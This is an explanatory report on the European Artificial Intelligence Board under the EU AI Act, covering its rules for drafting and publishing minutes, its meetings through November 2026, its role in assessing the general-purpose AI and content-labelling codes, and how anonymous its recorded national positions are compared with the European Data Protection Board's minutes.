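# The published minutes of the European Artificial Intelligence Board

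## The Board and the rules for its minutes

The European Artificial Intelligence Board (the Board) is an EU body that advises the European Commission and national governments on how to apply the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. Article 65 of the Act established the Board, which has one representative from each member state and held its first official meeting on 10 September 2024. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, serves as the Board's secretariat, so it writes the minutes of each meeting and must publish them in the Register of Expert Groups (the register), a public database of the bodies that advise the Commission. Everyone who attends has a duty of confidentiality, so outsiders ordinarily rely on the minutes to learn what happened.

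### What the Act regulates and who enforces it

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. *Commission brings medical, toys rules in line with AI Act* (Kroet, 2024) describes the Act as regulating AI tools according to the risks they pose to users and society. The Act prohibits some practices, places detailed duties on providers of high-risk systems, and requires labels on AI-generated content. Separate duties apply to general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many different systems.

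The EU's AI Office enforces the duties on GPAI models. National market surveillance authorities check most AI systems on the market, and national notifying authorities approve the "notified bodies" that test certain high-risk systems before sale.

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that simplifies and delays parts of the Act, changed how enforcement is divided between the two levels. It makes the AI Office the only enforcer for AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying GPAI model, and for systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. A company that sells a chatbot running on its own model now answers to the AI Office, while an unrelated firm that builds a recruitment tool on the same model normally answers to a national authority. Exceptions include AI in products that EU safety law already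 covers, and systems for critical infrastructure or the administration of justice. A national authority that suspects a provider under the AI Office's supervision can ask the AI Office to look into it, and the AI Office then has four months to announce whether it will act. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), gave 24 July as the date of publication and 27 July as the date of entry into force.

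The Board has none of these powers, so it cannot inspect or fine a company. Article 66 of the Act lists its tasks, which amount to advice, recommendations, written opinions and coordination between national authorities. It can act at the Commission's request or on its own initiative. The Omnibus did not amend Articles 65 and 66 (its amendments skip from Article 64 to Article 69), but it did give the Board some extra work. The legislators want the Board to recommend common objectives for AI literacy. The Commission must also take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion when drawing up guidance on how providers monitor high-risk systems after sale, though the decision stays with the Commission.

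### Members, chair and votes

Each government designates its representative for three years, renewable once. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 65*, a copy of the legal text, the representative must have enough authority at home to contribute actively and must serve as the country's single contact point for the Board. The European Commission's *Attendance List* (2024) for the first meeting consists mostly of ministries, although Kroet described the members as national regulators. Finland and Sweden sent their finance ministries, Poland its digital affairs ministry and the Netherlands its economic affairs ministry. Spain sent its AI supervision agency, and Austria's delegation included the University of Graz. Member states still had about a year to appoint their regulators, so the early minutes largely summarise remarks by government officials.

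Several participants may speak but not vote. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, attends as an observer, as do Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The AI Office also attends without a vote. The *Rules of Procedure of the European Artificial Intelligence Board* (2024), which the members adopted at their first meeting, allow the AI Office to admit other observers with the agreement of the Board and the Commission's departments. They also allow members to ask the Chair to send observers out for a particular agenda item, which affects the minutes.

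The Chair is always one of the national representatives. For the period up to 31 December 2025, the rules rotated the chair every six months, from Hungary to Poland to Denmark, the same order as the presidency of the Council of the EU. The AI Office convenes the meetings, drafts the agenda in consultation with the Chair and sends out the papers.

Most decisions need no vote, because members aim for consensus and the Chair can declare a document adopted unless someone objects. Any member can insist on a formal vote, in which each state has one vote and a proposal needs a simple majority of the members, 14 of 27, to pass. An abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against. In a written procedure, however, the AI Office records tacit consent if a member doesn't reply by the deadline, which can be as short as five working days. Adopting the rules of procedure requires a two-thirds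 majority, or 18 votes if all 27 representatives take part.

Much of the preparation happens in sub-groups, working groups of national officials that each take one subject. The Board creates them on terms of reference proposed by the AI Office, which also chairs them, although members may elect a co-chair from among themselves. The first two phases of sub-groups, complete by March 2025, included groups on GPAI and on regulatory sandboxes (supervised settings for testing AI). Article 65 also requires two permanent sub-groups, one for market surveillance authorities and one for notifying authorities. In a letter of 28 July 2025, the European Commission's *Member States’ nominations for ‘Phase III’ AI Board sub-groups* (2025), the AI Office asked for nominations to both and advised states that had not yet designated their authorities to nominate people provisionally. Another letter, of 24 September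 2025, the European Commission's *Member States’ nominations AI Board sub-group on transparency* (2025), concerned a sub-group on transparency, judging by its title.

### From the meeting to the register

Article 11 of the rules of procedure governs the minutes. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, drafts them "under the responsibility of the Chair", who is a national representative. The minutes must be "meaningful and complete" for every agenda item and for any opinion that the Board delivers. The same sentence defines them as a summary of the discussion, and a summary can cover every agenda item without recording who argued what. Article 11 does not require the AI Office to attribute remarks to countries, and in March 2025 the members agreed that anyone who wants a position recorded must ask for this while speaking.

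After a meeting, the AI Office has ten days to circulate the list of action points and thirty days to send members the draft minutes. The draft must also reach them at least fourteen days before the next meeting. In the ten meetings so far, this second limit would have shortened the time only once, between the meetings of 24 October and 4 December 2025. It fell on 20 November, three days before the thirty days ran out.

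Members then have seven days from receipt to object or ask for changes. The rule on acceptance appears to contain a drafting error. Under Article 11(2) the minutes "shall be considered accepted if members of the Board" have sent an objection or a revision request within the seven days. Taken literally, an objection would approve the minutes and silence would leave their status unresolved. The clause almost certainly lacks a "not", because silence already counts as consent in the written procedure and a deadline for objections makes little sense otherwise. The sentence also directly follows one about the special version of the minutes for observers, so a strict reader could argue that it covers only that version. No other clause in the rules explains how ordinary minutes become final, so it seems safe to assume that the members meant it for both.

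The minutes of the third meeting, held on 24 March 2025, illustrate the timetable. The European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025) is dated 23 April, the thirtieth day after the meeting, though an electronic time stamp at the end of the file is from the following morning. If members received the draft on 23 April, they had until 30 April to object. The action points were due by 3 April. On 2 April the AI Office was already acting on one of them, asking the member states for nominations to a new sub-group.

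None of these deadlines applies to publication. Article 16 requires the AI Office to publish the agenda, the list of participants and the minutes, but sets no date, so the absence of minutes from the register after 30 days is not a breach. The article also mentions only the minutes of the Board's own meetings. The AI Office must write minutes for the sub-groups too, which do a large part of the technical work, but the duty to publish does not expressly cover those minutes.

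Confidentiality limits what reaches the public at two points. Article 13, which refers to the general confidentiality clause in Article 78 of the Act, forbids members, officials, experts and observers to disclose information that they acquire or exchange in the meetings. Before publication, the AI Office may also redact parts of the minutes "where necessary", in consultation with the Chair. The rules do not require it to mark these redactions, which are separate from the observers' version of the minutes, where any item for which the observers had to leave the room is left out. In the March 2025 minutes, the numbering jumps from item 4 to item 6 and from item 7 to item 9. Lunch and a coffee break would explain the gaps, since the meeting ran from 10.00 to 16.45 and the executive summary mentions no further topics, but the minutes alone do not show whether anything was removed.

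The attendance list must identify the authorities and organisations present, but it names individuals only with their consent. The March 2025 minutes give only country codes. They list 26 member states; Romania is missing, either because nobody attended or because of a typing error.

Someone who wants more than the register offers can request access to minutes that the AI Office has not published or passages that it has redacted. Article 17 of the rules places the Board's documents under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's general law on public access to documents.

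### The meetings so far

The European Commission lists ten meetings on its page about the Board and directs readers to the register for the agendas, participants and minutes.

| Meeting | Date | Chair | Minutes located |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 September 2024 | Not established; the Commission hosted | No |
| Second | 10 December 2024 | Hungary | No |
| Third | 24 March 2025 | Poland | Yes, dated 23 April 2025 |
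| Fourth | 30 June 2025 | Poland, by rotation | No |
| Fifth | 24 October 2025 | Denmark, by rotation | No |
| Sixth | 4 December 2025 | Denmark, by rotation | No |
| Seventh | 20 March 2026 | Cyprus | No |
| Eighth | 11 June 2026 | Probably Cyprus | No |
| Ninth | 17 September 2026 | Not established | No |
| Tenth | 18 November 2026 | Not established | No; draft due to members by 18 December 2026 |

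A "no" in the last column means that an open search does not find the minutes. The AI Office may still have published them, since the register is a database and search engines may well miss files in it. The minutes of the tenth meeting may simply not be ready, because the time for drafting them has not run out. If the draft arrives on the last permitted day, members could object until 25 December.

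The Commission also publishes news items about meetings, which are easy to confuse with minutes. The European Commission's *Second meeting of the AI Board* (2024), for instance, lists the day's topics and identifies Hungary as the chair, and the Commission's *Seventh AI Board meeting* (2026) does the same for Cyprus. These items are useful for dates and chairs, but Article 11 does not apply to them, and members do not get seven days to correct them.

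The first row has no chair because, under the rules, Hungary's term was to begin in December 2024, at the first meeting after the one that adopted them. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Board kicks off work on uptake of AI* (2024) mentions only that the Commission was the host. For the last two rows, the Council presidency is at best weak evidence of who the chair is. Ireland holds the presidency in the second half of 2026, as DZS's *European AI Innovation Month* confirms, but the rule that tied the chair to a fixed rotation had expired by then.

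Meeting numbers are an unreliable way to find the Board's minutes, because sources count the early meetings differently. National delegates held a preparatory session on 19 June 2024, before the Act was in force. According to an account reproduced by IEU Monitoring (2024), the agenda included how to select a chair, how to take decisions and which sub-groups to create. Some writers count this session as the first meeting, which makes the September meeting the second. Kroet dates the September meeting to the 9th, a day earlier than the Commission does. In the March 2025 minutes, the summary describes the meeting as the third, but a page later the Chair opens "the second meeting".

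### The review of the rules and the dispute over the chair

The governments and the Commission disagreed about the rules before the Board adopted them. A week before the September 2024 meeting, Bertuzzi (2024) reported for the regulatory news service MLex, in *EU countries make significant changes to AI Board’s procedures, structure*, that national representatives had heavily amended the draft in an attempt to reduce the Commission's influence. Bertuzzi relied on internal documents. The final text did not settle how the Board would select its Chair or for how long. It required the Board to decide both by 1 January 2026 and amend the rules accordingly.

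At the March 2025 meeting, one representative proposed a sub-group to review the rules. Several others supported the proposal and the Board agreed by consensus, according to the European Commission's minutes, which do not identify the proposer's country. In a letter of 2 April, *Member States’ nominations for ‘Rules of Procedure’ AI Board sub-group* (European Commission, 2025), the AI Office gave governments until 15 May to nominate their officials.

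By the autumn Austria had drawn up a full proposal. *EU Commission's influence in AI regulatory body facing challenge* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported on 13 October that Austria wanted an elected chair with more power, a clearer definition of the AI Office's role, and new procedures for meetings and decisions. Austria may also have been the unnamed country of March, but neither source establishes this. Senior officials were to discuss the plan on 24 October, the day of the fifth meeting. It was unclear how much support the plan had. MLex's *EU AI regulators’ body set to change leadership structure to elected head* pointed to an elected head from early 2026.

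That timetable did not hold. On 25 November, Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's AI regulatory body set to retain rotating leadership model until mid-2026*, wrote that the talks had stalled. Governments could not agree on how to approach the changes in time for the 4 December meeting. They were instead due to decide there on six more months of rotation, with Cyprus likely to take the chair. Cyprus did chair the March 2026 meeting, so some extension must have been approved, presumably in December.

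It is unclear whether the Board has formally amended its rules since then. An open search finds only the September 2024 version, whose rotation of chairs ends with Denmark and so cannot fully explain how the Board chose its chairs in 2026. That version also required a review two years after adoption. The review was due on 10 September 2026, a week before the ninth meeting, and no public source reports a result. Until a newer text appears, the 2024 rules on drafting and publication are the best available guide to how the AI Office handles the minutes, though a clause may have changed.

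## What the minutes show about implementation and the general-purpose AI code

An open search finds only the minutes of the third meeting, which are four pages long. Less information is available about the other nine meetings. The Commission published news items about the first, second, seventh and tenth, and outside organisations described the fifth, eighth and ninth. The search finds only press reports about the chair for the sixth meeting, and only the date, 30 June 2025, for the fourth.

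Some of the news items may not reflect what happened at the meetings. The European Commission's item on the second meeting describes the events of 10 December 2024 in the past tense but is dated 9 December, so officials may have written it from the agenda.

### The March 2025 roundtable and its follow-up

The third meeting, on 24 March 2025, began with a roundtable on how each country planned to enforce the Act. Governments had until 2 August, a little over four months later, to designate their authorities. The Commission presented survey results on their tentative plans, and members then described their progress. According to the European Commission's minutes, they "referred to resource issues and challenges in finding technical expertise". That phrase could cover money, staff or both. The minutes don't include the survey's figures or the number of countries having difficulty.

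Several members asked for guidance on notifying authorities and on the notified bodies that they approve and monitor, which are often private testing companies.

Members also wanted a more coordinated approach to penalties. The Act caps the fines but leaves each state to write its own penalty rules, so the fine for the same breach could be much higher in one country than in another. Several members said successful implementation depended on harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that companies can follow to be presumed compliant.

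Most items in the minutes end with "next steps", so it is possible to check some of what the AI Office did afterwards.

| Next step in the March 2025 minutes | Public trace of it |
|---|---|
| Send members a summary of the survey | None found |
| Work on guidance about notifying authorities and notified bodies | No guidance among the Board's endorsed documents; in July 2025 the AI Office sought nominations to the sub-group for notifying authorities |
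| Work on guidance about penalties | No guidance among the Board's endorsed documents |
| Put standardisation on the next meeting's agenda as a separate item | Agenda of 30 June 2025 not found; the standards sub-group later produced three documents |
| Discuss the AI Continent Action Plan, the Commission's programme for AI investment and uptake, at the next meeting | Not found for June 2025; the Commission reported on the plan's first year in March 2026 |
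| Hold online briefings on 3 and 28 April 2025 | No account of either found |
| Ask states to nominate contact points for communication and compliance support | No request found |
| Ask for nominations to a sub-group on the rules of procedure | Letter of 2 April 2025 |

"None found" is weak evidence that the AI Office did nothing. It promised the survey summary to the members and could have sent it to them without publishing it. The missing guidance is harder to explain this way, because testing bodies and companies would want to read it too. But the Commission's list covers only documents that the Board endorsed, and the Commission could have issued guidance of its own elsewhere.

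The item in the last row of the table took twenty months to produce a result. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) reports that the Board, chaired by Ireland, endorsed new rules of procedure on 18 November 2026. The members will now elect the Chair for two years, and the rules will apply from the next meeting, which the Commission expects in early March. The news item doesn't mention whether the articles on minutes have changed.

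### National authorities and sandboxes

Some governments missed the August 2025 deadline for designating authorities. Pinto (2025), in *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, found that formal designation was still incomplete across the member states one week before it. Ireland designated authorities by regulation in 2025 but did not announce its central regulator, the AI Office of Ireland, until 30 July 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up*.

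The subject came up at most of the meetings for which there is an account. In December 2024 Malta, Finland and Slovenia presented their approaches to governance. ERTICO, a European partnership on intelligent transport, reported that at the fifth meeting, on 24 October 2025, members discussed the national challenges of applying the Act and what support they needed from the Commission. Digital Watch's *EU AI Board reviews AI Act implementation and tech sovereignty agenda* lists progress in establishing market surveillance authorities among the topics of the eighth meeting, in June 2026. In November 2026 member states were still presenting their work on appointing these authorities, more than fifteen months after the deadline, though some may have been describing appointments they had already made.

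The shortage of expertise probably persisted. *AI Board, focus su AI Act e cybersecurity* (The Watcher Post, 2026) reports that at its ninth meeting, on 17 September 2026, the Board discussed a programme to second staff from national market surveillance authorities to the European Data Protection Supervisor. The Supervisor oversees the EU institutions' use of AI, so national officials could gain practical experience there. The article describes the programme only as a possibility and gives no numbers or start date. The Board also discussed the governance of conformity assessment, the checks before sale in which notified bodies take part. Members had asked for guidance on this eighteen months earlier.

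Much less is public about regulatory sandboxes for testing AI. The Act originally gave every member state until 2 August 2026 to have one running. In March 2025 the Board admitted the European Forum for Innovation Facilitators, a network of financial supervisors that run similar schemes, as an observer to its sandbox sub-group. A year later, at the seventh meeting, members reviewed the national sandboxes' progress and exchanged good practice. Some presented their experience again in November 2026. The European Commission's item on the seventh meeting does not specify how many sandboxes existed or which countries were behind schedule.

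### Standards and the Digital Omnibus on AI

Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards for high-risk systems in a joint committee called JTC 21. The Commission first requested the standards in 2023 and replaced that request in 2025. Companies that follow a finished standard are presumed to comply with the law only after the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

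The European Commission's page about the Board lists three documents by the sub-group on standards. One is a public guide to the progress of the harmonised standards, and another tracks related work at international bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. The third is the most useful for learning what governments want. For it, the sub-group asked national delegations where they saw a need for additional or clearer standards over the next twelve months, and each sent a single answer after consulting its authorities, industry and researchers. The document gives much more detail than the March 2025 minutes, which have one sentence on standards. The three documents may be the sub-group reports that the Board endorsed in March 2026, of which there were also three, but the Commission's item on that meeting gives no titles, and the Board endorsed more sub-group documents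 in June.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would postpone the rules for high-risk systems, and by March 2026 the governments were negotiating the postponement. The Council of the EU (2026) justified it by citing delays in preparing standards and in setting up national governance and conformity assessment. Members had raised all of these subjects at the March 2025 roundtable. The minutes record no request for a postponement, and no source establishes that the roundtable influenced the Commission, but the AI Office had heard about the problem before the proposal.

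The negotiations could have given the Board a new task. The Commission's original mechanism tied the new dates to the availability of support measures such as standards. In December 2025 the presidency of the Council of the EU asked governments which option they preferred. One would have kept the mechanism but given member states or the Board a stronger role in assessing whether the support measures were adequate. Another would have removed the link to support measures. The adopted law sets a fixed date for stand-alone high-risk systems, 2 December 2027, according to Institute of Directors Ireland's *AI Round-Up*. The Board therefore has no such assessment to make.

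The only public account of the Board discussing the Omnibus covers the seventh meeting, on 20 March 2026, where the Cypriot presidency reported on the negotiations. The governments had already agreed on their common position in the Council on 13 March, so this discussion came too late to shape it. The sixth meeting, in early December 2025, would have been a more natural occasion for a debate, but no account of its agenda has turned up.

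AI literacy, meaning the skills people need to use AI systems sensibly, is the part of the Omnibus in which the Board was meant to have a role from early on. In answers to member states, circulated by the Council of the EU, the Commission argued that literacy takes too many forms for specific, generally relevant requirements. It suggested voluntary guidance and proposed that the Board work out a common understanding between the Commission and the member states. The Commission updated the Board on the resulting recommendations in September 2026, and in November member states presented their own literacy work, as Austria and Norway had done in December 2024.

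### Communication and compliance support

In March 2025 the Board also adopted by consensus an agreement on joint communication and support for companies that have to comply with the Act. The AI Office had prepared the proposal after a technical briefing. Several members wanted the future national authorities to have a central role and stressed that the Act should mean the same thing in every country. The minutes do not list the agreed actions, so outsiders can check only one commitment, the request for national contact points.

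Some support has appeared since. The European Commission runs an AI Act Service Desk that answers questions about the law, such as how it applies to AI agents. One of the Board's sub-groups and the medical device authorities' coordination group wrote questions and answers on how the Act fits together with EU law on medical devices, and the Board has endorsed them. Neither source presents this support as a result of the March agreement.

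Guidelines have been slower. At the March 2025 meeting, the AI Office described its plans for guidelines on classifying high-risk systems, which the Act required the Commission to issue by 2 February 2026. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Keeping Pace with the AI Act* (2026), the Commission opened a consultation on a draft only on 19 May 2026, and the consultation ran until 23 July.

### The drafting of the general-purpose AI code

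Providers of general-purpose AI models can use the voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Thirteen independent experts developed it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). These experts chaired the working groups in which companies, academics and civil society commented on the drafts. The Board heard from the drafters while they worked and had to assess the finished code.

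The chairs and vice-chairs presented their progress at the second meeting, on 10 December 2024. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* dates the first draft about four weeks before this meeting and the second draft nine days after it. The Commission's news item mentions the presentation but no reaction from the members.

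The third draft came out on 11 March 2025, thirteen days before the third meeting. The drafters had already taken in three rounds of feedback, according to the introduction reproduced in Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. At the meeting, the AI Office gave an update and, according to the minutes, members "welcomed the progress and recent changes" in the draft. Several members also called for more consultation of member states and longer consultation periods.

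The members may have meant that second sentence as a complaint about the code, but they may also have been referring to the guidelines or to the AI Office's way of working in general. The sentence names none of the seven subjects covered under the agenda item, which included the guidelines on prohibited practices, the guidelines on GPAI models and the template providers use to summarise their training data.

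The timetable for the code could explain the complaint. The public consultation on the third draft closed on 30 March, six days after the meeting, and the AI Office planned to brief the Board in detail on 3 April. A government that waited for the briefing before commenting would have missed the public deadline, but it could still have raised its points at the briefing or in the GPAI steering group, a sub-group that was due to attend. No account of the briefing has turned up, so it is unclear whether this changed anything.

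The AI Office also did not record in the minutes which changes members liked, which provisions they still wanted to alter or whether anyone opposed the draft. A reader cannot tell, for example, whether a government found the copyright commitments too weak or the safety commitments too burdensome.

The fourth meeting took place on 30 June 2025. The Commission received the final code ten days later, on 10 July, more than two months after the legal deadline of 2 May. Given the timing, the members very likely discussed the code at the meeting, but this is a guess without the agenda or minutes.

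### The adequacy assessment of 1 August 2025

Article 56(6) of the Act, as published on ai-act-law.eu, requires the AI Office and the Board to assess whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, and to publish their assessment. Article 53 sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, such as keeping technical documentation and having a copyright policy. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones.

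Under *Article 56*, the Commission could have imposed common rules if the code was not final by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found it inadequate. This clause does not mention the Board, so taken literally, a negative finding by the Board alone would not have given the Commission that power.

The Board and the Commission confirmed the code as adequate on 1 August, a day before the duties on GPAI models began to apply. The Board issued an assessment and the Commission an opinion. Digital Policy Alert and CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* summarise the reasoning in the Commission's opinion. The Board reached the same conclusion but may have weighed the points differently.

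The Commission compared the code's twelve commitments, which fall into chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, with the legal duties. It found that the code has clear objectives and practical tools, including a standard form for documenting a model. For models with systemic risk, the code covers cybersecurity and the reporting of serious incidents. It also requires providers to evaluate these models, for instance by red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and to use the results when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The Commission acknowledged that the code lacks formal performance indicators for measuring whether signatories achieve its aims, but considered the reporting commitments sufficient for the time being.

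The finding of 1 August has a modest legal effect. The code remains voluntary, and a provider that follows it can offer this as evidence of compliance when the AI Office investigates. The provider does not get the presumption of compliance that comes with a harmonised standard, and it must still obey EU copyright law. Article 56 also allows the Commission to approve a code by implementing act, which would give it "general validity" throughout the EU, but the finding was not such an approval. The finding is not permanent, because the AI Office is to coordinate updates to the code at least every two years, and the Commission can reassess the code if technological developments or experience of enforcement justify it.

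If the Board debated the assessment, the debate is probably not in the minutes of any meeting. The final code arrived on 10 July and the assessment followed on 1 August, but the Commission's list shows no Board meeting between 30 June and 24 October. The members must have decided by written procedure or at a session that the list omits. In a written procedure, silence counts as consent, so even a complete set of minutes might not show how many governments actively supported the code.

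### The 2026 code on labelling AI-generated content

The Board had a similar role in a second code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content. The AI Office asked governments to nominate officials to a sub-group on transparency in September 2025, as it began work on the code and the accompanying guidelines, according to a letter from the European Commission. Member states then submitted comments through the Board, and the drafters used these comments in the second draft, along with written feedback from hundreds of other participants. The chairs and vice-chairs of the working groups presented that draft and answered questions at the seventh meeting, in March 2026.

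This looks like an improvement for governments that had wanted more consultation a year earlier. The evidence is uneven, though, because the GPAI code had its own steering group in the Board, and governments may have used it to send comments that no public source mentions. The news item contains nothing about what the member states asked for, and the same gap exists for the GPAI code.

The Board returned to the labelling code at its eighth meeting, on 11 June 2026. On 9 July the Board and the Commission confirmed that the code was an adequate voluntary tool for companies that provide or use generative AI systems. This assessment also fell between meetings. The Board next met on 17 September, when it discussed how the code and guidelines could support the transparency rules that had applied since 2 August. The Article 50(2) duty on providers to add machine-readable marks to generated content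 takes effect on 2 December 2026, according to Institute of Directors Ireland.

### Briefings on AI safety

The AI Office's safety team briefed the March 2025 meeting on recent technical developments in AI. The minutes cover this item in four sentences and name no specific model, capability or risk. They record "a keen interest" among members in working together more closely on AI safety, but do not describe what form this might take.

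Later accounts are a little more specific. In September 2026 the Commission described new capabilities of frontier AI, the most advanced systems, and discussed recent incidents with the members, according to The Watcher Post. It also presented an action plan on cybersecurity and AI, which includes infrastructure for testing the cybersecurity capabilities of frontier systems. In November the Board again reviewed capabilities and incidents, and also the automation of AI research and development. The Chair of the Scientific Panel, the independent experts who advise on enforcement, attended to discuss how the panel could work with the Board. Neither account identifies the incidents or mentions any decision the Board took in response.

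## National positions and how outsiders have used the minutes

### The wording of the March 2025 minutes

The AI Office did not attribute any remark to a named country in its minutes of the March 2025 meeting. Poland appears only as the chair and in the list of participants. The minutes refer to "several AI Board members" six times and to one speaker twice, first as "one AI Board representative" and later as "one AI Board member", who may or may not be the same person. Elsewhere they refer only to "AI Board members", without a number.

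"Several" could mean three of the 26 countries listed or more than half of them, and a plural with no quantifier is even vaguer. Two members or nearly all of them might have wanted a more coordinated approach to penalties, so a reader can't rank the members' requests by support. The phrase "asked questions and made comments" occurs four times, sometimes with no indication of what the questions were.

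The Commission's side of the meeting is easier to follow because the AI Office named Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen as the speaker on AI strategy and the safety team as the source of the technical briefing. Outsiders can see what the Commission presented and promised, but not which government asked for it.

The minutes also show little disagreement. The Board took five decisions by consensus, including the adoption of the agenda, so a government's doubts would not appear in the minutes if it let a decision pass.

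### The agreement on recording positions

The members discussed this problem, or a similar one, at the end of the same meeting. Under "any other business", one member made suggestions about the level of detail in the minutes and others commented. The AI Office did not record whether that member wanted more detail or less. The Board then agreed that members who want their position in the minutes must "explicitly indicate so during their interventions".

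Positions are therefore anonymous by default, and a government has to decide during the meeting whether to give up that anonymity. A member could still ask for a change to the draft minutes a week later, but the agreement doesn't cover that case. It also doesn't say that a recorded position will carry the country's name. A sentence such as "one member opposed the proposal" would arguably satisfy the agreement, though a government that asks for its position to be recorded would presumably want to be named.

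Governments are also likely to ask for their positions to be recorded by name only when it helps them, for example when they want to show a national parliament that they resisted something unpopular. Any named positions that appear in later minutes will therefore be a poor sample of what governments argued.

The agreement came at the end of the day, so it can't have shaped the earlier discussions, and the March minutes don't show whether members use it. Later minutes could, but an open search finds none. It is therefore unknown whether the AI Office has ever attributed a position to a named country, and unclear whether the agreement still applies.

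### The arguments for and against anonymity

The Board does not appear to have publicly explained its anonymous wording, so most of the arguments here are inferences from its rules and the practice of similar bodies.

The rules of the European AI Board forbid participants to disclose what they exchange in meetings, and minutes with names would disclose more than minutes without them. This can't fully justify leaving out names, because the same rules require the AI Office to publish the minutes.

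Candour is probably the better argument. In March 2025 officials talked about a shortage of resources and technical expertise. They might be less willing to admit this if companies, journalists and political opponents could read which country was short of staff. Many members also work for national ministries, and their governments negotiate EU legislation in the Council, where a position on record in the Board could limit their options.

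The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, has a similar concern. It is separate from the European Data Protection Supervisor, who observes the AI Board. In its minutes for May 2026, the EDPB (2026) lists protecting its decision-making among the possible grounds for redaction, even for decisions it has already taken. At that meeting, the Austrian authority reported that an outside party, whose name is redacted, had asked it detailed questions about the EDPB's ongoing work. In response, the Chair stressed "the importance of speaking with one voice".

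The AI Board's rules require "meaningful and complete" minutes. A critic could argue that an account of a debate on penalties isn't meaningful if readers can't tell who took which position. This is a weak legal argument, since the rules require only a summary. The accountability argument is stronger, because national parliaments and voters can't find out from the minutes what their government's official argued for in Brussels.

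Outsiders have also had few other ways to engage with the Board. In about April 2026, Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency surrounding the establishment* complained that the AI Office had not announced the members of the Advisory Forum seven months after applications closed. It described the Forum as the Act's only formal mechanism for gathering input from a range of stakeholders for the AI Office and the Board. The complaint was not about the minutes, but they matter more to outsiders while no such forum exists.

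The need for candour seems a good reason to keep frank admissions and unfinished negotiations confidential. It is harder to see the harm in naming the countries that wanted longer consultation periods.

### How the European Data Protection Board writes its minutes

The EDPB is a useful comparison because it too consists of national representatives, with a secretariat at EU level. The table compares the minutes of the AI Board's March 2025 meeting with those of the EDPB's meetings in December 2024, January 2026 and May 2026.

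| | AI Board | EDPB |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | No country named, apart from the chair | Often names the authority that presents an item, seldom those that respond |
| Decisions | "By consensus" | "Unanimously", or a count of votes |
| Confidential items | None marked | Item number and the rule that applies |
| Redactions | No statement either way | A notice of the possible grounds, in two of the three sets |
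| Status of the text | Date of the document only | Date on which the members adopted it |

At the EDPB's May 2026 meeting, the Swedish authority explained why it might request an opinion on a provision of data protection law, and the Bulgarian authority spoke about the efficiency of the meetings. Cyprus complained that the organisers of a conference in Antalya had not given it documents or confirmation of its registration. Each had raised its own item. When others joined in, the EDPB referred to them in phrases much like the AI Board's, such as "one EDPB member".

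The EDPB's minutes are more revealing on a contested subject. In December 2024 the EDPB adopted an opinion on how data protection law applies to AI models. According to the EDPB's *100th Plenary meeting* (2025), 26 EU members voted in favour, one voted against and one abstained. The minutes don't name the two members that didn't vote in favour, but they do describe some of the discussion. For instance, some officials in the preparatory group thought a list of factors for judging people's reasonable expectations was long enough, while others wanted more practical examples.

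The EDPB isn't always this forthcoming. In January 2026 it adopted a joint opinion with the European Data Protection Supervisor on the Digital Omnibus on AI. The EDPB (2026) recorded that the members discussed the text and "made some modifications", which is no more informative than the AI Board's usual phrasing.

The EDPB does better by counting votes and marking what it withholds, but it does not offer a model of full attribution. The AI Office could adopt both practices without identifying any government, although a body that works by consensus may have few votes to count.

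### What the participant lists reveal

The list of participants in the March 2025 minutes leaves out Romania. The country had taken part in the Board's first meeting, where its Authority for the Digitalisation of Romania represented it. The March list also has an unexplained entry, "EU", alongside a separate one for the European Commission. Given the slips in the numbering elsewhere in the document, the list is weak evidence that Romania stayed away. An absence would not be remarkable, though. Latvia is missing from two of the three EDPB attendance lists, including the one for December 2024. (That list has only 27 EU members for 28 votes, so either somebody voted by proxy or the list is incomplete.)

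The attendance list for the first meeting, in September 2024, is more informative than country codes because it names the bodies each member state sent. Ten member states sent representatives from a ministry responsible for the economy, industry or enterprise. Most of the others sent a digital ministry or agency. Italy also sent its cybersecurity agency, and Hungary a state agency for digital policy. Five delegations included staff from their country's Permanent Representation, the diplomatic mission that negotiates in the Council, according to the European Commission. No member state sent its data protection authority.

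The list doesn't establish what any country argued. It is only a guess that an economy ministry cares more about compliance costs than a data protection authority does, and a government may well settle its position among several ministries beforehand. The list is mainly useful for finding out which department to question. It also predates the August 2025 deadline for designating national authorities, so some countries may have since changed whom they send. The rules require the register to list the Board's members, so it should have the current names.

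### Press reports and national documents

Press reports give more detail on national positions than the minutes do. An open search found only one report that ties a single member state to a detailed position, Bertuzzi's October 2025 article on Austria's plan for an elected chair. Bertuzzi's September 2024 report on the draft rules, based on internal documents, treats the governments as a group.

A later article gave more detail on the reform but did not say who wanted it. On 4 November 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *EU AI regulators' body set for staged reform as chair’s term* that representatives were due to decide how long an elected chair would serve and how often the term could be renewed. The first election could have come as early as December, but the governments kept the rotation going.

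These reports appeared before the meetings at which governments were to discuss the plans, when companies and campaign groups could still lobby those governments. The minutes come too late for that. But MLex is a subscription service and its readers can't inspect the internal documents, so it is hard for anyone else to check whether MLex has summarized a country's position fairly.

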